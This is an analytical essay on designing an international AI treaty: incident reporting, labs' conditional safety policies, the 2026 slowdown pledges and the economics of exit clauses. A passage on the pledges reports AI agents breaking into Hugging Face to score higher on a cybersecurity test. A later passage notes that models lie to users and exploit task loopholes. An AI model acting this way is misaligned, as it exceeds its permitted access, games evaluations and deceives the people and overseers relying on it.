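**A duty to report.** Anthropic has proposed American rules that would make developers report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An AI treaty could use the same deadline for a preliminary account, but should require a first warning much sooner, because other members' companies may be vulnerable to the same attack. A full account will take longer. Fireworks, an American company that runs AI models for customers, discovered a breach on October 6, 2026, suffered another on October 23, and published an updated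 account on November 9 (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The thieves had taken billing information, datasets and other AI-related data.

**A security review before any release.** Members would have to show that they had closed the breach and could protect a stronger model before they trained one. Google DeepMind's safety framework already recommends level 4 security once models can automate AI research to a certain degree. But the framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), emphasizes that the whole frontier field must adopt it. A company that tightens security alone may fall behind its competitors, and a treaty could require all of them to do the same.

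Choosing the reviewers would be awkward. Chinese inspectors who learned enough to certify an American company's defenses would also learn how to defeat them. Each government could certify its own companies, but it would be tempted to go easy on them when it wanted the limit lifted. Experts from a third country could attempt break-ins and report only whether they succeeded, which would reveal less about the defenses. Governments could also help companies pass by sharing classified intelligence about attackers, which developers lack, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

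A member whose model is stolen still has the model, and usually has far more chips to run it on than the thief does. The member could use both to find and repair the software flaws that the thief is likely to look for. This requires no new training, so a treaty that limits only training already permits it. A treaty that also restricts how members use their models could relax those rules for named security teams.

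Members need to be able to defend against an outsider with a powerful model even if nobody steals one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose published weights anyone can download, was about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. Training a more powerful model for defense should be a last resort, because someone could steal that model and use it to attack.

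Members could also act against the outsider directly, as MIRI's Protective Actions would allow. The outsider's chips are a better target than the stolen model, since copies of the weights could survive anywhere.

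## How have AI companies' promises that depend on rivals held up?

AI companies have already made safety promises that they may loosen if a rival is careless, and these are the closest thing to a track record for conditional limits on AI. The promises are in the companies' safety policies, which describe the protections a developer will have in place before it trains or releases a model with dangerous abilities. They are much weaker than treaties because nobody ratifies them, companies can change them without a notice period, and a company owes its competitors nothing under them. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their policies and to justify any material change within 30 days, but developers can make the change before justifying it.

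### What the policies allow when a rival is careless

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, has the most detailed rule. OpenAI rates its models on their abilities in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in improving AI itself. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and one rated Critical could open new routes. (Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.) If another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires in the same area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and then meet these conditions:

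- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to show this.

The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if a terrorist can get the same help from another developer's unprotected model. That is partly true, but a second poorly protected model could still add to the danger, for instance if it is better at the task or stays available after the first developer fixes its mistake.

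The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only partly does. Suppose protections were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be safer than the rival. If other companies had the same rule, they could all end up only slightly safer than the least careful company. Only the first condition could prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

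Anthropic's exception was narrow at first, but the company later widened it. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. It envisaged loosening the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, it added a footnote allowing it to lower its own requirements if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Its reasoning was that it would then be adding little to the danger. If it did lower its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't promise to stay safer than the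 rival.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework is looser still. It recommends some protections for the whole industry, such as the security level mentioned earlier, and says Google's own adoption may depend on what other developers do. This works more like an entry-into-force condition than an escape clause, since the promise may never take effect. Google doesn't name the companies that must act first or say how many would be enough.

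### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to stop training even if its competitors did not. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research.

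Anthropic's other reasons had less to do with rivals. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Politicians in Washington had turned against regulation, and the company didn't think it could reach the highest levels of security without government help.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to publish regular reports on risk and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It will delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

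METR's policy director, Chris Painter, read a draft and told Time that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities. Painter also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

The condition about being ahead seems to deserve more concern than it received. If three developers were within weeks of each other and all had Anthropic's new rule, each could sincerely say it wasn't clearly ahead, and none would have to slow down however dangerous their models became. Under the old rule, all three would have had to stop. On the other hand, if a company expects to break a promise under pressure, it is better to withdraw it beforehand. Anthropic had never publicly paused training under the old policy, so nobody knows whether it would have.

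### The slowdown pledges of September 2026

Within months, in June, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. All the leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. According to an account from Fudan University, the labs would be in several countries, and a lab that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine, and said Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

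In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI didn't wait for a rival to pause too, presumably because the failure was its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns like these were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify.

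*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, sets out a three-step plan. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. It would give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. This would let others confirm a slowdown later, though it doesn't slow anything down itself.

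The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked AI progress. Anthropic can't do that alone, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult, so they would need government support. Competitors that agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) found it unclear whether American enforcers would allow such an agreement.

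The third step depends on authoritarian governments, especially China's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be even harder. He compares the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each country with a deterrent.

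### A slowdown no longer than the lead

Amodei's plan has something like an escape clause. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he writes that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. If they slow by more than that, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

Companies can therefore use each month of their lead only once. A developer that works at half its former speed loses a month of lead every two months, so the seven-month lead that Finke estimates would last 14 months. It might last somewhat longer if the follower slows down as it closes the gap, as in Gan's model.

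This doesn't give companies as much time as Amodei wants. He says in his first essay that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. In his second, in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if they used up the whole lead, they would reach only the bottom of that one-to-two-year range, and China would have caught up. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably requires an international agreement.

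A longer lead would allow a longer slowdown, which is one reason to keep advanced chips away from China and to restrict distillation. Amodei supports both measures. But they also make the plan look to China like an attempt to hold it back, and the third step needs China's agreement.

### How the others replied

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed the same day that companies needed to pace the frontier, and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. He later said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of these replies included a date or amount for any slowdown.

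David Sacks, a former White House AI official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an industry getting rules written in its own favor) or an election-season stunt. That is a fair challenge to a company that says slowing down is urgent. But Sacks also argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, so a company that accepted his dare would have faced that criticism instead.

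In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

Chinese commentators mostly saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt by the leading companies to preserve their position. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the Beijing analyst Zhang Xiaorong says the calls would let the leaders turn a short-term technical advantage into lasting barriers for everyone else. Liu Dian, of Fudan University, argues that big companies could absorb the cost of audits and testing, while smaller ones would struggle. The newspaper also points to Anthropic's huge purchases of computing power and to OpenAI's release of a new flagship model that month. Asked about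 Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper global governance of AI.

The Global Times is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in this argument, but companies that ask a competitor to slow down while they keep buying chips should expect suspicion. The September statements contained nothing China could check. The evaluators might eventually help with verification, but only if Chinese officials trusted them.

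### An accord without a speed limit

On September 29, the day he rejected a slowdown, President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding." The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

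The accord adopted the part of Amodei's plan that each company could carry out without its rivals' help. According to Basu, the companies were to press ahead and police themselves. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start." Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

Companies have begun to act on the promise about evaluators. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has started working with evaluators. But METR's October investigation, described earlier, shows that a company can still keep a lot from the public.

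### Six weeks

Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei announced that it would delay training its next model from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from teams that improve its models' abilities, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic did not require any other company to act first. This is the closest it has come to meeting Sacks's challenge, and to the kind of unilateral pause it stopped promising in February.

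Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland thinks it matters less. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this slightly understates the effect. The delay stops one large training run, but Anthropic's researchers keep running experiments and improving their methods.

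The two judgments are compatible. A six-week delay could matter to a company trying to release its model before a competitor does, and still make little difference to when somebody builds a dangerous one. If the estimate is about right, though, the delay uses up very little of the lead over China, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a slowdown that used up much more.

Another of Anthropic's measures could have a larger effect. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapidly accelerating progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the automation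 of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That exception depends on the danger, not on what rivals do, but Anthropic would decide whether it applied.

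### Has any company used a rival as its reason?

No company appears to have publicly cited a rival's conduct as a reason to lower a particular safeguard, though there has been at least one plausible occasion. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 switched on stronger protections against the misuse of their models for biological weapons. xAI released its Grok 4 model that same July without a safety report. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly criticized this, but neither company said that xAI's conduct entitled it to relax its own safeguards.

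This is mild evidence that a rival clause needn't start a race to the bottom, but OpenAI had little reason to use the clause. Filters that block questions about pathogens cost a developer little, and few customers notice them. Using the clause would also have required OpenAI to publish its decision and show that it was still safer than xAI, which would have been awkward.

Stopping a training run is a much greater sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to do so, citing its competitors. The policy had a footnote for this purpose, but using it would have required Anthropic to identify a rival that was creating a serious risk. Because Anthropic could rewrite the whole policy, it didn't have to meet that condition, and it replaced the policy on the more general ground that others were moving ahead.

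Governments would probably abandon a limit more slowly than companies have, because a state can't rewrite a treaty alone. The Baltic states took nine months to leave the landmine convention, and they had to do it in public. A company can test a competitor's released model to see how weak its safeguards are, while a government may have only intelligence reports about a secret foreign project. But antitrust law doesn't stop governments from agreeing with each other to slow down, and they can force their own companies to comply.

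Governments may face similar pressure from competition, however. A defense ministry could adopt, unchanged, Amodei's rule that a slowdown must not last longer than the lead, and it would probably estimate its lead more cautiously than a company would.

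## When does a right to leave strengthen an agreement, and when does it weaken it?

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without any formal penalty, whereas trade agreements usually impose one for suspending a commitment. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models what happens when the penalty for escape is too low or too high. It makes the standard argument that a way out can make an agreement easier to reach and more likely to last.

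### What the price of escape does

In the model, two countries trade a single good. Each government cares about its consumers, who want low tariffs, and about its own firm, which earns more when high tariffs protect it. The firm's political influence changes from year to year, and neither government can predict by how much. Both governments do better when both keep tariffs low, but each does best if it raises its own while the other's stay low.

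Without an escape clause, each government can only threaten to stop cooperating forever if the other cheats. This threat deters cheating only if

δ ÷ (1 − δ) × (P − N) > B

P is what a government expects from a year of cooperation, and N is what it expects from a year without cooperation. δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives next year relative to this one, and B is the most it could ever gain from a year of cheating. The weak point is B, because if a bad enough year for the firm is possible, it will eventually come and end cooperation for good.

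An escape clause lets a government raise its tariffs for a while if it visibly pays a cost. The other government puts up with this because it may need the clause itself one day, and cooperation then resumes. To see why the size of the cost matters, suppose that breaking the limit for a year gains a government 3 in an ordinary year and 30 in a bad one, and that keeping the agreement alive is worth 12. (These numbers are invented, and in the full model the 12 would itself depend on the cost.)

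| Cost of using the clause | In an ordinary year | In a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The government uses the clause | It uses the clause |
| 8 | It keeps the limit | It uses the clause, then returns |
| 20 | It keeps the limit | It leaves for good, because it won't pay 20 to save something worth 12 |

If the penalty for using the escape clause is 2, the agreement restrains neither government. If it is 20, the agreement collapses in the first bad year, as it would have without the clause. The two governments in the model therefore choose a moderate penalty before they sign. They agree on it easily because they are identical. Rosendorff and Milner acknowledge that unequal countries would disagree, since a government that gives in easily to lobbyists would want a smaller penalty than one that doesn't.

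The clause also makes the initial agreement easier to negotiate. The political scientist James Fearon argued that governments haggle harder over an agreement they expect to last, because they will have to live with its terms for longer. The original terms matter less if governments can suspend their obligations temporarily in a bad year. This could help them agree on an AI limit that might last for decades.

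Trade history broadly supports the idea that governments use an escape clause less often when they must compensate other members. Governments used GATT's main safeguard clause, which required compensation, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the antidumping rules, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times after 1970.

Requiring a government to prove that it qualifies for an escape clause can apparently deter abuse as a fine would. This requirement, rather than compensation, may have kept the safeguard clause from being abused. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes research by Krzysztof Pelc showing that compensation and retaliation gradually came to play a trivial part. Governments instead had to show that their circumstances met stated criteria, and others could challenge them before a tribunal, as they did over the American steel tariffs of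 2002.

The supreme-interests clause requires neither payment nor proof, so a state that uses it mainly has to wait. This delay is poorly targeted, because a government that wants to leave after changing its mind about AI can easily wait out six months' notice, while one watching an outsider finish a data center may not be able to. A penalty that fell equally on both, such as losing access to shared computing, would discourage needless exits more than a delay that did the same harm to justified ones.

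### Where an AI limit differs from a tariff

Rosendorff and Milner thought their model applied less well to arms control, where agreements have rarely allowed temporary escapes, though the naval treaties of the 1930s did. They argued that voters and interest groups pay less attention to weapons than to trade, and that the armed forces often help negotiate the treaty, so governments face fewer surprises at home. A limit on AI would probably be more like a trade agreement in this respect, because it would restrain some of the world's richest companies, which would lobby against it.

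In the model, bad years have domestic causes and hit the two countries independently, whereas an outsider's advance would alarm every member of an AI agreement at once. Rosendorff and Milner say that shared shocks, such as the arrival of a competitor from a third country, wouldn't change their main result. That is plausible for tariffs, since both countries can protect their industries for a year and then lower tariffs again.

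This argument is less plausible for AI, because the benefit in the model comes from members returning to compliance, and restoring a compute limit doesn't undo the training done in the meantime. Withdrawal includes no provision for returning. The theory therefore supports a temporary suspension with a penalty more than the permanent exit without penalty that most AI drafts have copied from arms control, and it only partly supports even the suspension.

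### How common exit clauses are, and how often states use them

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) argues that a right to leave works as insurance. It encourages more states to join and lets them promise more, because they can get out if the agreement turns out badly. But after they join, the same right tempts them to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. It also makes members who intend to stay invest less in an agreement that their partners may abandon. In an AI agreement, a member that expected others to leave might keep its training teams together and its chips ready, which would make its own exit easier.

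During negotiations, strict exit rules also put off governments that aren't serious. Helfer adds that once a treaty is in force, an easy exit lets members leave if they would otherwise break it habitually. This second effect may matter more for an AI limit, because a secret training run does more harm than an announced departure.

Most treaties allow exit. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied a random sample of 142 treaties registered with the United Nations. According to Helfer, 60% had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements had none. Most of the treaties were between two states, so the sample is weaker evidence about treaties with many members. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) used a later random sample of 234 treaties. Of these, 70% had withdrawal clauses and 19% had escape clauses in the narrower sense of a temporary release.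 Only 13 had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in treaties where each member would gain by cheating on the others. They also found longer initial waiting periods, during which no member may leave, in treaties meant to bind a government's own successors. An AI limit would face both problems. However, these results show only what negotiators chose, and not whether the longer periods stopped any member from leaving.

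The Paris climate agreement barred members from giving notice of withdrawal during its first three years, and then made them wait another twelve months to leave. President Trump announced an American exit in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020, the day after the election he lost. His successor rejoined, ending that first absence after 107 days. A similar rule in an AI treaty would keep members in through most of a presidential term, but it would also hold them to the limit for four years even if an outsider raced ahead in the first month.

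States use their exit rights, but rarely. Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. According to Helfer's later chapter, these came from just 191 of the 5,416 treaties in the data, an average of about eight exits for each treaty that any state left. Some of this clustering, which looks like contagion, is harmless, because states often leave an old labor or shipping convention together when they are joining its replacement.

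Banning exit doesn't reliably keep states in. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, although neither organization's charter provided for withdrawal. All of them returned within a few years, and the organizations treated their absence as a pause in participation. Helfer takes this to suggest that banning exit may not be the best way to promote cooperation. However, leaving the World Health Organization didn't free a state to build something the other members feared, as leaving an AI agreement might.

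### Does one exit lead to others?

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) measured how leaving a treaty affects later cooperation. The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, with 74,255 ratifications and 572 cases in which a state left while others stayed. Schmidt compared how often the remaining members and other states joined agreements with the leaver before and after each of the 222 initial exits.

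Schmidt reports that in the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with that state. Countries outside the treaty showed no significant change. The effect was larger when the exit attracted more public attention, and it extended to agreements on other subjects only after exits from security or economic treaties. An agreement limiting AI would concern both security and economics, and an American or Chinese exit would attract wide attention, so the effect might be larger than average.

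Even so, a government that believes its security is at stake won't stay in a treaty to avoid losing one agreement in thirteen. The study also compares leaving with staying, not with cheating, so it can't test Finke's assumption that a lawful exit damages a state's reputation less than a violation does.

Schmidt set aside the later exits because a 2019 study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had found that one state's departure makes others more likely to follow. But *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, using data from 1815 to 2014, finds that a single member's exit generally doesn't affect whether an organization survives. The risk of collapse rises with the share of members that leave. Surprisingly, the departure of a region's dominant power is associated with survival, and many of these powers come back, often after reforms.

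Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, argues that other countries are unlikely to follow the United States out of agreements, because public support in those countries stays largely intact. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *After Exit*, describes a more mixed record, in which some institutions decay after the United States leaves and others prove resilient.

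These findings are reassuring about a small member leaving an AI agreement, but much less so about a superpower leaving. Most international organizations are still useful to the remaining members after one leaves, but a compute limit would do little for China once the United States had left, however much the public supported the treaty.

Members may also differ in how readily they would misuse an escape clause. Human-rights treaties let governments suspend some rights during an emergency, and Helfer summarizes two studies of how governments have used this power. One, covering 1976 to 2007, found that stable democracies, where courts and voters could punish abuse, were the most likely to use it. The other found that autocracies violated more rights during declared emergencies, including rights that the treaties never allow governments to suspend. It found no such increase in democracies. An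 AI clause that relied on voters and judges to stop governments from invoking it on a pretext would therefore restrain some members much more than others.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these considerations trade off for a government deciding whether to join. Count staying out as 0, and suppose:

- Mutual restraint is worth *r* = 10 to each member.
- An outsider overtakes the members with probability *p* = 0.15.
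- Being overtaken costs a member *L* = 100 if the limit still binds it, and *l* = 30 if it is free to respond.
- With an escape clause, some member leaves needlessly with probability *q*, and any needless exit ends the limits for everyone.

The value of joining is then

without the clause: *r* − *pL* = 10 − 15 = −5

with the clause: (1 − *q*)*r* − *pl* = 10(1 − *q*) − 4.5

The government stays out if the agreement has no escape clause, but if there is one, its decision depends on *q*, which in turn depends on how many partners it has. If each member has an independent 5% chance of leaving needlessly, the chance that at least one member does so is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 0.23, in a group of five and about 0.64 in a group of twenty.

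| Case | Value of joining with the clause |
|---|---|
| Five members | 3.2 |
| Twenty members | −0.9 |
| Five members, and a needless exit starts a race that costs each of them 20 | −1.3 |
| Twenty members, but only the two leading ones can end the limits by leaving | 4.5 |

With five members, the clause turns a bad deal into one worth joining for the government. With twenty, joining is no longer worthwhile, because somebody will probably leave without good reason. Even with five, it isn't worthwhile if a needless exit leads to a damaging race. The clause still improves on −5 in all three cases.

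The last row drops the assumption that any exit ends the limits. Evidence on international organizations suggests that this assumption is too pessimistic about exits by small members. If only an American or Chinese exit would end the limits, *q* falls to about 0.10 and a large membership does no harm. The results also depend on the assumption that members' exits are independent. If all five members would leave for the same reason, such as a worldwide recession, *q* is only 5% and joining is worth 5.0.

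A charge for leaving, as in Rosendorff and Milner's model, could also make the large agreement worth joining. Suppose a charge of 5 cut each member's chance of a needless exit from 5% to 2%. For twenty members, *q* would fall to about 0.33, and joining would be worth 2.2. Members would also owe the charge when they left in a real emergency, which lowers that value by 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, to about 1.4.

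The clause doesn't always help. With five members and no charge for a race, four ranges of *p* give different answers:

| Chance that an outsider overtakes | Best choice for the government |
|---|---|
| Below about 3% | Join, preferably without a clause |
| About 3% to 10% | Join either way, preferably with a clause |
| 10% to about 26% | Join only if there is a clause |
| Above about 26% | Stay out |

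Below 3%, the clause protects members against something that will hardly ever happen, but it also makes the limits easier to lose.

This helps explain why the MIRI draft and Finke's proposal treat exit so differently. MIRI's enforcement plan is meant to make *p* very small, while Finke assumes members may not be able to do that. If the MIRI draft is right about enforcement, a generous exit right does more harm than good, whatever one thinks about the value of racing.

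### Does racing reduce the loss?

The illustration assumes that when an outsider overtakes a member, the member loses 100 if it is bound by the agreement but only 30 if it is free. The clause's whole benefit comes from that difference. Call the free member's loss *l*. With five members, the clause makes the agreement worth joining only if *l* is below about 52, and having the clause is worse than having none if *l* is above about 85. If racing doesn't reduce the loss, so that *l* is also 100, joining is worth −7.3 with the clause and −5 without it.

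Scher and colleagues argue that racing achieves nothing when the outcome is superintelligence. Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody can read from those numbers why it made a choice, or edit them to give it particular aims. Current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' best efforts. The hardest problems may appear only when a system is so capable that people couldn't recover from a mistake.

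If that is right, a careful country has no method of control that a careless one lacks, so its winning the race would change only who makes the fatal mistake. Racing would also add projects. If two projects each had an independent 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 19%. A member that expected a race would also have less time for safety research, and the agreement was mainly meant to provide that time.

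A government that shares MIRI's fears would also reject the calculation's value of 0 for staying out, because it would expect life without an agreement to be far worse than −5. It would join without an escape clause, and would not want the other members to have one either.

People who worry more about being overtaken can point to harms that arrive well before superintelligence. Scher and colleagues list several, including AI that weakens nuclear deterrence and tempts a country to strike first, and AI surveillance that helps a few people hold extreme power. They think humanity would probably survive these, but a government also has to ask whether its own country would. If its models are as good as its rival's, it can defend its networks, protect its deterrent and refuse demands. It may be able to do none of these while still bound by a limit, so the gap between *l* and *L* could be very large.

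A version of this argument applies to superintelligence too. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless outsider has a 50% chance. If the careful developer builds superintelligence first and can then stop the outsider, racing reduces the danger by four-fifths. But the careful developer has to stay careful while it races. If haste raises its own risk to 45%, racing barely reduces the danger, and if it can't stop the outsider after winning, the world faces both risks. The argument from MIRI's critics therefore holds only if the leader has better safety methods, enough of a lead to use them, and some way to stop everyone else.

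Nobody has shown that the leading developers have such methods for superintelligence. MIRI has the stronger argument about that danger, though it is more certain of the outcome than the evidence warrants. The worry about being overtaken is better founded for the weaker systems an outsider would build first. If an outsider had just passed a limit as low as MIRI's, members could respond by matching its model, but they would have no comparable reason to go far beyond it. The value of an escape clause therefore depends on how far it releases members from the limits, as well as when. Withdrawal releases them completely, which is hard to defend on either view.

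The two camps will probably have to negotiate one agreement, so a drafter who agrees with MIRI might still accept an exit clause to bring in a government that doesn't. In the illustration with five members, the chance that nobody leaves needlessly and no outsider overtakes is 0.77 × 0.85, or about 66%. To someone who thinks an open race would be fatal, a two-in-three chance that the limits hold is much better than a stricter treaty that nobody signs. The clause is a poor choice if the same governments would eventually have signed without it. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the risks better, so they have less reason to offer an exit clause.
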